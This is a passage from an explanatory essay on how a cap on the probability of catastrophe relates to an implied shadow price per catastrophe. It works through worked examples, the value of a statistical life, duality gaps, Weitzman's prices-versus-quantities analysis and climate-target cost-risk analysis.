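A second hypothetical government faces the same options but has no cap. It subtracts λ dollars from an option's benefit for each unit of risk and picks the option with the highest B(x) − λp(x). This is an expected-value calculation with λ in place of V, the dollar loss from a catastrophe.

If the second government uses λ = 500 trillion dollars, a risk of 1 in 10,000 scores 100 billion minus 50 billion, or 50 billion. Half that risk scores 45.7 billion, and twice that risk scores 41.4 billion. The score is highest at exactly 1 in 10,000, the same risk the first government reached because of its cap.

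This works for any concave b. The graph of a concave function never rises above its tangent, and the tangent at c has slope λ. So for every level of risk p,

b(p) ≤ b(c) + λ(p − c).

Subtracting λp from both sides gives b(p) − λp ≤ b(c) − λc, so no level of risk scores higher than c. A government with a cap and a government with the matching price therefore choose the same level of risk, and an observer who saw only that choice could not tell which rule either government was using.

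Going from a price to a cap is easier still, because it requires no assumption about the shape of the functions, as Everett (1963) showed in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, restate the theorem. An option that maximises B(x) − λp(x) also brings the most benefit of all options that are no riskier than it is, because an option with more benefit and no more risk would have had a higher score. Everyone who trades benefit against risk at a fixed price therefore behaves as if they had a cap, set at whatever risk they end up running. Going from a cap to a price is harder because, without concavity, there may be no price that reproduces a given cap.

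A cap can also imply more than one price. The traveller with the morning flight leaves at 5:40 because of a 1 per cent cap on the chance of missing it. A traveller with no cap would make the same choice if they thought that missing the flight was as bad as losing anywhere between about 56 and 83 hours of sleep. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) makes a similar point about problems whose functions have kinks, which need not have a unique shadow price. In such cases an observer can infer only a range of prices from the cap.

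### Engineers who look for the price on purpose

Engineers often enforce a limit on risk by searching for the price that matches it, so λ can affect real decisions and is not just a by-product of the algebra. In Everett's procedure, as Brooks and Geoffrion describe it, one guesses a multiplier, finds the best option at that price, checks how much of the limit it uses, and guesses again. In the invented example, a first guess of 1,000 trillion dollars leads to a risk of 0.25 in 10,000, well under the cap, so the price is too high. A guess of 400 trillion leads to 1.56 in 10,000, so the price is too low. At 500 trillion the risk equals the cap, and the search ends.

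Space engineering uses limits of this kind. According to *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2016), when ground operators made the last course corrections for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, they had to keep the probability of a successful landing at or above 91 per cent for Spirit and 96 per cent for Opportunity. For problems with a single limit on risk, the paper's method is to try different values of λ until the resulting risk matches the limit.

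*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) uses a simulated rover that must cross a grid to reach a goal. Shorter paths pass more rocks, and the rover sometimes moves in a random direction, so shorter paths carry a higher risk of a crash. The designer wants the shortest path on which the probability of a crash is at most α. To find it, the designer looks for a penalty λ such that a rover trained to maximise its total score, with λ points deducted for a crash, stays within that limit.

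The designer of that rover has no view about how many points a crash deserves. The penalty is whatever number produces the desired behaviour, and a government could fairly say the same about its 500 trillion dollars. But whether the government can disown that figure depends on what else it believes about the value of lives.

### From catastrophes to lives

If the catastrophe is human extinction, dividing λ by 8 billion gives a price per life. The table shows this price for three caps in the invented example.

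| Cap | Best benefit available | Shadow price per catastrophe | Price per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion | $500 trillion | $62,500 |
| 1 in a million | $10 billion | $5,000 trillion | $625,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | $1 billion | $50,000 trillion | $6.25 million |

Each time the cap becomes a hundred times stricter, the benefit falls to a tenth and the price rises tenfold.

US agencies have an official figure to compare these with, the value of a statistical life. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the idea with a hypothetical survey. If 100,000 people would pay an average of 100 dollars each for a safety measure that prevents one death among them, the value of a statistical life is the total, 10 million dollars. It is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

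The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at 14.2 million dollars, under an update to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) that took effect in March 2026. The US health department's central estimate is 14.1 million, with a low estimate of 6.6 million and a high estimate of 21.5 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*).

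All three prices in the table are below even the low estimate. The price at a cap of 1 in 10,000 is less than 1/200 of the Department of Transportation's figure. Raising that cap by 1 in a million would expose each of 8 billion people to an extra 1-in-a-million chance of death. At $14.2 million a life, fair compensation per person would be $14.20, but the extra benefit would be only about 6 cents.

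Someone who set a cap of 1 in 10,000 and also accepted the official value of a life would be running far more risk than their own values allow, even though the limit sounds strict and 500 trillion dollars is several times the world's annual output. Tightening the cap from 1 to 0.99 in 10,000 would cost about 501 million dollars and prevent 8,000 deaths on average. The same money spent on road safety, at 14.2 million dollars a life, would prevent 35. The government can say that it never endorsed a price of 62,500 dollars a life, but it still has to explain why it turns down such a cheap way of saving lives.

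There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the American figure. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives separate values for the United States, groups of countries at different income levels, and the world. Kearsley assumes that the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income. If average income worldwide were a fifth of the American level, the same assumption would give about $2.8 million per life. The price at a cap of 1 in 10,000 would still be too low by a factor of 45, but the price at 1 in 100 million would now be more than twice what it should be.

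Counting future generations, whom the division by 8 billion leaves out, would instead lower the amount per life. If there were a hundred times as many future people as there are people alive today, and their lives counted equally, the 500 trillion dollars would come to about 620 dollars a life.

The price also depends on which projects are available. At the same cap of 1 in 10,000, the choice between options A and B implied a price of at least 44,500 trillion dollars per catastrophe, which is 89 times the price in the square-root example. If every project in that example were worth ten times as much, the price would be ten times as high under the same cap. Someone who picks c before knowing what benefits it will rule out is therefore agreeing to whatever price the projects turn out to imply, rather than choosing one. So it is unfair to accuse them of secretly valuing a life at 62,500 dollars.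 A fairer criticism is that they committed to an exchange rate without finding out what it was.

### Starting from the price instead

Anyone who dislikes the implied price can instead choose a value per life and calculate the matching cap. A value of 14.2 million dollars per life means a λ of about 114,000 trillion dollars, which gives a cap of 1 in 516 million in the invented example. The programme would then bring 440 million dollars instead of 100 billion. The US health department's low estimate of the value of a life would give a cap of about 1 in 110 million, and its high estimate would give about 1 in 1.2 billion.

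European electricity regulators already use roughly this method to limit the expected number of hours a year in which supply falls short of demand. Elia (2024), which operates Belgium's high-voltage grid, explains that the limit depends on the cost of new capacity and the value of lost load, which is the monetary loss when a megawatt-hour goes undelivered. Extra capacity is worth building as long as the losses it would prevent exceed its cost, and the limit is set at the point where they no longer do. Anyone who thinks the limit is too strict or too lax can argue about the two figures it is based on.

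Other regulators have moved away from stated prices. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported that in January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that new clean air rules would avoid by reducing fine particles and ozone. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), EPA's reason was that comparing costs with dollar benefits had suggested more certainty than the evidence supported. EPA said it would consider other techniques and would still quantify the cuts in emissions. Critics accused it of valuing life at nothing. But ACUS's old observation still applies, because anyone who can estimate what a new rule will cost and how many deaths it will prevent can work out a price.

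### Benefits without a common unit

Some people favour limits because they think safety and ordinary benefits have no common measure. Andrieu, Cohen and Vázquez-Abad (2007), in *Stochastic Programming with Probability Constraints*, recommend a constraint for this situation. Their example is a pressure that kills someone if it goes too high. They argue that staying alive is hard to add to a list of financial objectives, so it is better to limit the probability of death and minimise cost within that limit. But they expect the multiplier to measure how the lowest achievable cost responds to what they call the "accepted, but arbitrarily fixed, level of risk". The multiplier is therefore a price in money, even though nobody assigned a monetary value to death.

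Only the benefit needs a unit, and λ is measured in that unit per catastrophe, whether it is dollars or hours of sleep. When the benefit is lives saved, by a new vaccine for example, λ is a number of lives per catastrophe, and comparing it with the harm of a catastrophe requires no dollar value of life. If λ is below 8 billion lives per extinction, the last bit of risk the government accepted kills more people on average than it saves.

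A cap implies a price only if the benefits can be measured in some unit. Applying the cap requires only a ranking of the options, since the rule is to take the best one that qualifies, but calculating the shadow price requires knowing how much better one option is than another. Suppose the government scored each project by the logarithm of its dollar benefit. The projects would keep the same order, and every cap would lead to the same choice as before. But the shadow price would no longer be in dollars, and it would rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold each time the cap became a hundred times stricter. Someone who thinks the benefits of a technology can be ranked but not measured can therefore deny that their cap has a hidden price. But they also cannot say how much benefit the cap gives up, which most people would want to know before choosing one.

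## Where the cap and the price come apart

In the square-root example, a government with a cap of 1 in 10,000 runs the same risk as one that charges itself 500 trillion dollars per catastrophe. The cap in that example can be read as an expected-value calculation that leaves out its most important figure, the price of a catastrophe. But the example assumes that the options form a smooth concave curve, that the curve never moves, and that a single government makes the only decision. When any of these assumptions fails, a cap and a price can lead to different choices.

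### Three options and no matching price

Suppose the government has only three options:

| Option | Probability of catastrophe | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 |
| M | 0.9 in 10,000 | $20 billion |
| R | 2 in 10,000 | $100 billion |

Under a cap of 1 in 10,000 the government chooses M, because R exceeds the cap and S brings no benefit.

A government that uses a price λ instead of a cap scores each option as B − λp. M beats S if 20 billion dollars is more than 0.00009 × λ, so λ must be below about 222 trillion dollars. M beats R if the extra 80 billion dollars from R is less than 0.00011 × λ, so λ must be above about 727 trillion. No price meets both conditions, so the government never chooses M. It chooses R at prices below 500 trillion and S at prices above that. At exactly 500 trillion, S and R both score zero, while M scores minus 25 billion.

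A graph of benefit against risk shows why M never maximises B − λp, whatever the value of λ. At M's level of risk, the straight line from S to R is at 45 billion dollars, well above M's 20 billion. Maximising B − λp means lowering a line of slope λ onto the graph until it touches an option. Because M is below the line from S to R, the lowered line always touches S or R first.

Mathematicians measure the mismatch by the duality gap. For any λ ≥ 0, the maximum of the Lagrangian B(x) − λ(p(x) − c) among the options is at least the best benefit available under the cap, because the Lagrangian of any option that respects the cap is at least as large as its benefit. In this example, the lowest such maximum is 50 billion dollars, at λ = 500 trillion. The best option under the cap brings 20 billion, so the gap is 30 billion. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control*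 (2025) explains that when the gap is zero, a penalty of the right size can replace the limit.

A small gap may not matter. For the traveller with the morning flight, the gap is worth about three minutes of sleep, because leaving at 5:40 keeps the risk slightly below the limit. Even so, many prices lead to that same departure time.

It is hard to say how common serious gaps are. A gap can appear only where convexity fails, and Xie (2017), in *Relaxations and Approximations of Chance Constrained Stochastic Programs*, writes that chance constraints cause severe nonconvexities except under very special conditions. But *Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming* (2022) proves that the gap is zero for the risk-constrained problems it studies, even when they are nonconvex.

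The number of decisions matters too. Suppose the government had a hundred separate programmes, each with its own S, M and R at a hundredth of the size. Choosing R for fifty programmes and S for the other fifty would use up a total cap of 1 in 10,000 and bring 50 billion dollars, so the gap would disappear. A regulator of many minor hazards can therefore treat a cap and a price as nearly interchangeable, but a government deciding about one very dangerous technology may not be able to.

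### A coin flip that satisfies the cap

Even with a single programme, the government can get an average benefit of 50 billion dollars by tossing a fair coin and carrying out R on heads and S on tails. The probability of catastrophe is then half of 2 in 10,000, which is exactly the cap. The average benefit is 30 billion dollars more than M brings, which equals the duality gap.

*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* proves that the most a planner can gain by choosing at random equals the duality gap. In the paper's example, a driver wants to keep the chance of failure to 1 per cent. One route costs 20 and fails 0.5 per cent of the time, and the other costs 10 and fails 1.5 per cent of the time. Only the first route meets the limit on its own, but choosing between them by coin flip gives a 1 per cent chance of failure at an average cost of 15. In *Computing Optimal Joint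 Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) show that, for systems that make a series of decisions, a lottery between two policies is always enough to close the gap.

Someone who maximises expected value never prefers a lottery to the best of its prizes, because the lottery's value is an average of theirs. At a price of 500 trillion dollars, S, R and the coin flip all score zero, but under the cap the government strictly prefers the coin flip to S, M and R. Bordley and Pollock (2008), in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, list this preference for a coin flip among the properties of chance constraints that engineers may find unpalatable, since it could mean choosing a product's final design by tossing a coin.

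The coin flip also illustrates the conflict with the independence axiom that Abrahamsen and Aven found in safety engineering. The axiom implies that anyone who prefers one option to another should also prefer a gamble that offers the first to an otherwise identical gamble that offers the second. The government prefers M to R because only M is under the cap. But suppose it has to choose between two coin flips that both give S on tails. With M on heads, the risk is 0.45 in 10,000 and the average benefit is 10 billion dollars. With R on heads, the risk is 1 in 10,000 and the average benefit is 50 billion. Both gambles are under the cap, so the government chooses the one with R.

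The government's preference has reversed, although M and R have not changed and the gambles are identical on tails. The reversal also means that if the coin lands heads, the government has to carry out R, which has twice the permitted risk. If it applied the cap again at that point, it would abandon R and choose M.

A defender of caps could forbid this by applying the cap to each project that the lottery might select. But the same uncertainty can arise without a lottery. Suppose scientists think a new technology has a 50% chance of being harmless and a 50% chance of carrying a 2 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe. The overall probability of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, which an ordinary cap allows. If the defender rejects the project because one of the two possibilities exceeds the cap, they need a reason not to divide the possibilities further. Described in enough detail, each possibility either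 includes the catastrophe or doesn't, so the rule would ban every project with any risk of catastrophe.

Accepting the lottery and saying that only the total probability matters is more consistent, but it can have surprising results when a system makes many decisions. Schmid and colleagues warn that the best policies under a cap can be "controversial", because they may include an action that will probably fail when every safe action is expensive. If that situation arises once in 20,000 runs, even certain failure there would use only half of a cap of 1 in 10,000. A government with a price might make the same choice, but only if safety in that situation cost more than the price.

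Some other cautious rules also favour lotteries. *"Dice"-sion–Making Under Uncertainty* shows how to construct a problem in which a lottery beats every definite choice, for any measure of risk that reflects a dislike of not knowing the probabilities and meets a mild continuity condition. Still, the failure of independence is probably a more serious objection to caps than the failure of continuity. Bordley and Pollock report that a review of the debate by Fishburn and LaValle (1998) found that continuity was the only standard axiom a person could defensibly violate. They would advise someone who rejects continuity to consider only designs with no chance of failure, which in most engineering problems are unaffordable or do not exist.

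### When the benefits change

A cap and a price that allow the same level of risk may allow different levels when the benefits change. Suppose a technical advance doubles the benefit at every level of risk in the square-root example, so that b(p) = $20 trillion × √p. A government with a fixed cap of 1 in 10,000 still runs that risk, but its shadow price doubles to $1,000 trillion. A government with a fixed price of $500 trillion accepts more risk until the marginal benefit falls to $500 trillion per expected catastrophe. This happens when $10 trillion / √p = $500 trillion, which gives a risk of 4 in 10,000. The table also shows what happens if benefits fall by half.

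| Benefits | Fixed cap: benefit obtained | Fixed cap: shadow price | Fixed price: risk | Fixed price: benefit obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | $50 billion | $250 trillion | 0.25 in 10,000 | $25 billion |
| Original | $100 billion | $500 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion |
| Doubled | $200 billion | $1,000 trillion | 4 in 10,000 | $400 billion |

If a catastrophe is as bad as losing 500 trillion dollars, the fixed cap is too strict when benefits are high and too lax when they are low. With doubled benefits, the government with the cap ends up 50 billion dollars worse off than the one with the price, after subtracting the expected loss from catastrophe. With halved benefits, it accepts an expected loss of 50 billion dollars in return for a benefit of 50 billion, so the programme has no net value. This second result may surprise people who think of caps as the cautious choice.

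Bordley and Pollock make a similar complaint about product design. Suppose the most profitable design allowed by a cap leaves out a safety measure. A designer following the cap would leave it out whether including it would reduce profit by a few dollars or a hundred billion. A court might well hold the company liable in the first case but excuse it in the second.

The worked example is a beam of fixed height and length. The designer chooses the width that minimises the beam's mass while keeping the chance that it bends too far below a cap. The best width under the cap does not depend on the material's density. But if the beam is part of an aircraft wing and a lighter material of the same stiffness becomes available, widening the beam requires less extra fuel than before. It would then make sense to use some of the saving to make the wing safer, but a designer who follows the cap has no reason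 to do so.

The general problem is familiar in economics. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked when a regulator should require a fixed amount of something, such as clean air, and when it should set a price and let producers decide the amount. If the regulator knows all the costs and benefits, the two methods are equivalent, because any result it can get with one it can also get with the other. A footnote makes an exception for cases without convexity, such as S, M and R.

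The methods differ once the regulator has to act before it knows the costs. To apply Weitzman's analysis to catastrophe, treat safety as the good, and the benefits that people give up to obtain it as its cost. Let K be the rate at which the cost of one more unit of safety rises as safety increases, and let H be the rate at which the value of one more unit falls. Let σ² be the variance of the cost of one more unit, which measures the regulator's uncertainty. When the uncertainty is small, the average advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is approximately

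Δ = σ²(K − H) / (2K²).

A price is therefore better if K is greater than H. For someone who maximises expected value, reducing the risk of a given catastrophe from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 is worth exactly as much as reducing it from 1 in 10,000 to zero. H is then zero, so a price is better.

In the square-root example, suppose the government must fix its rule before it learns whether benefits will be at the original level or double, and thinks the two equally likely. With a price of 500 trillion dollars, the programme is worth 125 billion dollars on average after subtracting expected losses. With the best fixed cap, which is 2.25 in 10,000, it is worth 112.5 billion, or 12.5 billion less.

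Fixed quantities work better than prices if the value of safety changes abruptly near the chosen level. Weitzman's examples include a rescue operation that fails with too few aircraft and gains nothing from extra ones, and a river that becomes unfit for swimming at a certain level of pollution. Nothing comparable happens to the world when the probability of extinction passes 1 in 10,000. To use Weitzman's argument for quantities, a defender of caps would have to show that safety is worth much more just above the line than just below it, which is what people who raise the sharpness objection deny.

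A cap can still offer better protection against a serious mistake. Suppose the government underestimates the loss from a catastrophe by half and uses a price of 250 trillion dollars. It then runs a risk of 4 in 10,000 with the original benefits and 16 in 10,000 if they double. If it had used the same mistaken figure to set a cap based on the original benefits, the risk would have stayed at 4 in 10,000 even if the benefits doubled. Weitzman thought planners would often prefer quantities for a related reason, which is that they are better for avoiding very bad planning mistakes. But he also argued that neither method is easier to set correctly, since finding the right quantity takes the same information as finding the right price. So the government still needs a good estimate of V to choose the cap well.

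### Two firms under equal caps

Two firms can also have different shadow prices at the same time. Suppose both have a cap of 1 in 10,000, but the first has the original benefit curve and the second has the doubled one. The first produces 100 billion dollars of benefit at a shadow price of 500 trillion, and the second produces 200 billion at a shadow price of 1,000 trillion. The regulator has treated the firms equally, but it gives up twice as much benefit at the second firm as at the first to prevent the same catastrophe.

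Now let the first firm reduce its risk by 1 in a million and the second increase its risk by the same amount. The first loses about 500 million dollars and the second gains about a billion. Further shifts are worth making until the shadow prices are equal, which happens when the first firm has a risk of 0.4 in 10,000 and the second has a risk of 1.6 in 10,000. The common price is then about 791 trillion dollars. Total benefits have risen from 300 to about 316 billion, a gain of 16 billion with the same summed risk. (If the firms' risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is a few billionths higher than before, because the two are slightly less likely to coincide.)

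This example should trouble people who refuse to put any price on catastrophe. The loss in the case of doubled benefits depended on pricing a catastrophe at 500 trillion dollars, which a defender of caps can reject. In this example, the 16 billion dollars is available with almost no loss of safety, whatever price one puts on a catastrophe.

The natural remedy is to cap the total probability and let the firms trade. Weitzman mentions a similar proposal by Dales for pollution, in which the government fixes the total and a market divides it. But trading works less well when the traded goods are not perfect substitutes. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quotas can then be more efficient, even if the exchange rate reflects the expected value of each good. Risks of extinction are close to perfect substitutes, because the harm is the same whichever firm causes it.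 But if a catastrophe is any accident with more than 100 deaths, one firm's worst accident might kill 200 people and another's 2 million. Trading one risk for the other at equal probabilities could make everyone much less safe while the total probability stayed within the cap.

### Equivalent in what sense?

Specialists in chance constraints have disagreed about how useful it is to show that the two approaches are equivalent. In 1968, *Chance-Constrained Equivalents of Some Stochastic Programming Problems* showed that several types of problem in which a planner minimises an expected loss have equivalents with limits on probability. In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), Hogan, Morris and Thompson criticised the practical use of such results. They compared chance constraints with recourse models, in which the planner can correct a shortfall after it occurs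 and counts the expected cost of doing so. Building on Garstka's distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence, they argued that moving between the two approaches loses much of the practical usefulness. They found little evidence in published applications that people used chance constraints with the necessary care, and called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

Charnes and Cooper, two of the method's inventors, answered in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* (1983). They said that the critics had contrived a very simple example to indict all chance-constrained programming, and had then analysed it wrongly. Hogan, Morris and Thompson maintained in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984) that the issue was tangential and did not affect their conclusions.

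S, M and R are enough to show that the approaches are not equivalent in general, even if one example contains an error. The doubled benefits show that even an exact match can be temporary. But the critics' alternative suits heating oil better than extinction. An oil company can estimate what emergency supplies would cost. Extinction has no repair whose cost could be estimated, so a recourse model for it would have to rely on V.

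The argument resumed in 1987, after Jagannathan had tried to analyse chance-constrained problems with a utility function. LaValle objected in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming"* that adding the function had produced a problem that was not equivalent to the original. Jagannathan offered a counterexample in *Response* and said that LaValle had relied on a misstated result. Nau then re-examined the question of equivalence in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)*, along with another known difficulty, that information can have negative value under a cap.

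Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, considers investors who want the highest average wealth subject to a limit on the probability of ruin, meaning that their wealth falls below a survival level. Arzac uses a theorem by Harry Markowitz about investors who care only about average wealth and the probability of ruin. If they also accept the axioms of expected utility, they must rank portfolios by average wealth minus a fixed penalty times the probability of ruin, which has the same form as B − λp. These investors can therefore satisfy the axioms only by putting a price on the probability of ruin, and no utility function can represent a fixed cap.

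In Arzac's example, an investor divides money between two risky assets. Three portfolios are worth considering:

| Share in the first asset | Probability of ruin | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 0.89 |
| 67% | 55% | 0.97 |
| 100% | 75% | 1.12 |

Few people would accept such high chances of ruin, but the arithmetic would be the same with smaller ones. An investor with a limit of 60 per cent chooses the 67 per cent portfolio. This portfolio beats the 50 per cent portfolio only if the penalty for ruin is below about 0.4, and it beats the 100 per cent portfolio only if the penalty is above about 0.75. No penalty meets both conditions, so the portfolio is not optimal for any utility function in the class that Markowitz's theorem allows. A coin flip between the other two portfolios has the same 55 per cent chance of ruin as the 67 per cent portfolio and a higher average wealth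 of about 1.0.

The result applies only to that class. An investor who also cares how far wealth falls below the survival level might have good reason to choose the 67 per cent portfolio. Arzac also proves that the problem does not arise when returns are normally distributed and average returns are above the survival level, because every solution under a cap is then optimal for some penalty. For other cases, Arzac recommends finding the best portfolio under each cap, discarding those that no penalty supports, and choosing among the rest.

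Arzac points out that Everett, whose theorem links prices to caps, wanted a way to reach the options that prices miss, whereas Arzac wanted to exclude them. Which of them is right about M depends on what the government cares about. If it cares only about the average benefit and the probability of catastrophe, and accepts the axioms, M is a mistake. If it has decided to make a definite choice and to allow a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, M is the best it can do, and it is a limitation of prices that none of them leads there.

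### A value or a by-product

The shadow price of 500 trillion dollars might be how bad the government thinks a catastrophe would be, in which case it chose a cap of 1 in 10,000 because that is the right amount of risk at that price. Or the government might have chosen the cap on other grounds, and the price is just a result of the cap and the options that happened to be available.

Both readings fit a single choice in the square-root example, but they imply different later choices. A government committed to the value will raise its cap to 4 in 10,000 when benefits double and lower it to 0.25 in 10,000 when they halve. It will want the two firms to shift their risks until their prices are equal, and it will never choose M over both S and R. A government committed to the cap itself will leave it unchanged and choose M.

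Some users of chance constraints evidently put something like a finite value on avoiding the bad outcome. Arzac notes that proponents of the method in finance admitted that the final choice of limit may depend on how much expected wealth it costs. But a philosopher who says that no benefit could justify a risk above 1 in 10,000 can't be read this way, because anyone who puts a finite value on avoiding catastrophe believes that a large enough benefit would justify such a risk.

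The by-product reading is correct for people who actually keep the cap fixed. Their rule is not a form of expected value, because their choices over time do not fit any single price. They can also answer the charge that they value the same catastrophe at 500 trillion dollars in one firm and 1,000 trillion in another, because on their view neither figure is a valuation. But they cannot use the apparent consistency of expected value to defend their rule. They have to explain why the permitted risk should stay the same when the reasons for running it double or halve in strength. If they have capped each firm separately, they also have to explain why they would give up 16 billion dollars for no gain in safety, or else agree to cap the total.

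A defender who adopts the value reading avoids these problems, but the cap then depends entirely on an expected-value calculation done at a particular time, and the government should change it whenever the benefits change.

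## A temperature target turned into a price: the climate case

The most thorough attempt to work out the price implied by a probabilistic limit comes from climate economics. Governments have agreed to keep global warming below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, but nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to emissions, so no policy can guarantee success. The target therefore has to specify a probability as well as a temperature. Economists often use 66 per cent, because UN climate decisions around 2010 called for a "likely" chance of success, which climate scientists use to mean at least 66 per cent.

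Written as a chance constraint, the target is:

maximise W subject to Pr(T_max ≤ 2°C) ≥ 0.66.

W is the total welfare people get from consumption, with later years counting for less, and T_max is the highest temperature the world reaches. The constraint caps the probability of crossing 2°C at 34 per cent. This cap is far looser than 1 in 10,000, and crossing 2°C is a much less definite disaster than extinction, but the mathematics is the same.

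Neither number has a precise origin. Otto and Held (2022), in *Targets in International Climate Policy*, describe how a German government advisory council argued for the temperature in 1995. The council added a margin of 0.5°C to the highest global average temperature of recent geological history, 16.1°C. The resulting ceiling of 16.6°C is 2°C above the pre-industrial average of 14.6°C. The council did not justify the margin, and without it the target would have been 1.5°C. Held (2020), in *Cost Risk Analysis*, attributes the margin to "a bit of faith" in modern civilisation's ability to adapt, and points out that 2 is a conveniently round number.

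*Efficient climate policies under technology and climate uncertainty*, by Held, Kriegler and colleagues (2009), gives an early estimate of what such a constraint costs. It used MIND, a model of the world economy in which a planner divides investment between fossil and renewable energy, and required a 75 per cent chance of staying below 2°C. Meeting the constraint cost 0.8 per cent of gross world product. This is the cost of the whole constraint, not its shadow price. A government that finds this cost acceptable can adopt the target without estimating the damage from warming.

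### From a constraint to a penalty

Schmidt, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Climate targets under uncertainty*, proposed a method for making the exchange rate explicit, which they called cost-risk analysis. Their original motive was that a planner with a cap can be worse off for expecting to learn more about the climate. The method drops the constraint and subtracts a penalty for risk from welfare instead. In its later form, the planner maximises

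W = Σ_t Σ_s p_s [U(t, s) − βR(T(t, s))] e^(−δt).

Here s is a possible state of the world, defined by how strongly the climate responds, and p_s is its probability. U is the utility of consumption in year t, and R is a measure of the risk at temperature T. The last factor discounts later years at the rate δ. The price β is the amount of utility the planner will give up to avoid one unit of risk.

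Economists find β by working backwards from the target. In Held's method, they choose a form for R, solve the model for different values of β, and keep the value at which the best policy has exactly the required chance of staying below 2°C. This is essentially Everett's search for a multiplier. They then keep β fixed and use it for problems that the original constraint handles badly, such as what to do if climate policy starts decades late.

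One could also ask people directly what they would pay to avoid the risk. Calibration has the advantage of using a target that governments have already agreed on, but it assumes that they set the target as if they were weighing risk against cost. Held acknowledges this and describes the resulting preferences as "non-lexicographic", so the method cannot represent anyone who would refuse to exceed the cap however much it cost to stay under it.

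### Why a fixed penalty can lead to giving up

In the version Schmidt and colleagues proposed, R was the probability of crossing 2°C. The planner then maximises something of the form B − λp, and β is an ordinary shadow price.

A fixed penalty for crossing 2°C can lead the planner to abandon emission cuts after learning more about the climate. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the penalty is worth 10 trillion dollars. Scientists then discover that the climate responds very strongly to emissions, and that staying below 2°C would cost 15 trillion. Accepting the penalty is now cheaper. Because the penalty is the same at 2.1°C as at 4°C, the planner then gains nothing from further cuts, and the best policy is to stop them altogether. When Neubersch, Held and Otto tried this version in MIND, they found solutions in which the planner abruptly went back to business as usual.

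Held, Neubersch and Roth (2020), in *Evaluating Delayed Climate Policy by Cost-Risk Analysis*, argue that supporters of the 2°C target would never want this. They compare the target to a speed limit. Politicians use evidence to set the limit, but the danger does not change suddenly there, so a driver who cannot slow down to 50 still has no reason to speed up to 150.

Giving up would make more sense if 2°C were a physical threshold and crossing it did all the damage. Held accepts this point. A limit on the probability of catastrophe can share the temperature target's flaw of ignoring how far a threshold is exceeded. This happens when the event can be more or less bad, such as an accident that kills more than 100 people. A penalty on the probability of extinction avoids the flaw because extinction does not come in degrees.

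### A penalty on every degree

Neubersch, Held and Otto published a repair in 2014, starting from a principle called the Axiom of Sacrifice Inhibition. Suppose the best total for the world's future emissions is E, but a delay has already committed the world to emitting an extra amount d. The new best total should then be E + d and no higher, because missing the target is not a reason to miss it by more.

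Held proves that a planner can be sure of obeying this principle only if the penalty is convex in emissions, which means that each extra tonne adds at least as much to the penalty as the one before. A fixed penalty fails the test because it jumps at the line and is flat afterwards. The simplest penalty that passes is zero up to 2°C and rises in a straight line above it:

R(T) = 0 if T ≤ 2°C, and R(T) = T − 2°C if T > 2°C.

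Added up over time, this gives a number of degree-years. Ten years at 2.5°C, for example, count as five degree-years, before discounting.

The new β is a price per degree-year, so it is not the Lagrange multiplier of the original constraint. Held's derivation shows how the two are related. Let V(E) be the highest welfare from consumption that is possible with total emissions E, let q(E) be the probability of crossing 2°C, and let r(E) be the expected number of degree-years above it. The best policy under the cap satisfies V′(E) = λq′(E), and the best policy under the penalty satisfies V′(E) = βr′(E). The calibration makes both conditions hold at the same E, so

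β = λ · q′(E) / r′(E).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that at the target another 100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would be worth 2 trillion dollars to the economy, raise the chance of crossing 2°C by 5 percentage points, and add 4 expected degree-years above 2°C. Then λ is 40 trillion dollars per crossing and β is half a trillion dollars per degree-year. Both prices lead to the same emissions, but they are not interchangeable in a calculation.

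The governments that agreed to the 2°C target said nothing about degree-years. The economists chose a straight line because it is the mildest penalty that avoids the flaw. Held accepts that steeper curves would also work. An economist who squared the excess temperature could calibrate a different β to the same 66 per cent, and would then treat 4°C as four times as bad as 3°C instead of twice as bad. One temperature and one probability are not enough to determine which curve is right.

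### How closely the two methods agree

Neubersch, Held and Otto used MIND to compare the cap with the calibrated penalty, with the required chance of staying below 2°C set at 40, 50, 60, 66 or 70 per cent. At every level the two methods produced similar policies until 2050, after which the cap allowed higher emissions. At the 66 per cent level, cutting emissions cost 1.3 per cent of consumption under the cap and 1.5 per cent under the penalty. Each figure is the permanent percentage cut in consumption that would reduce welfare as much as the policy does.

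The difference arose because temperatures in that version of MIND could fall again once emissions stopped. Under the cap, a planner whose policy had a 66 per cent chance of staying below 2°C gained nothing from extra cooling, and went back to investing in fossil fuels after 2050. Under the penalty, it was still worth paying for cooling in states of the world where the temperature was above 2°C.

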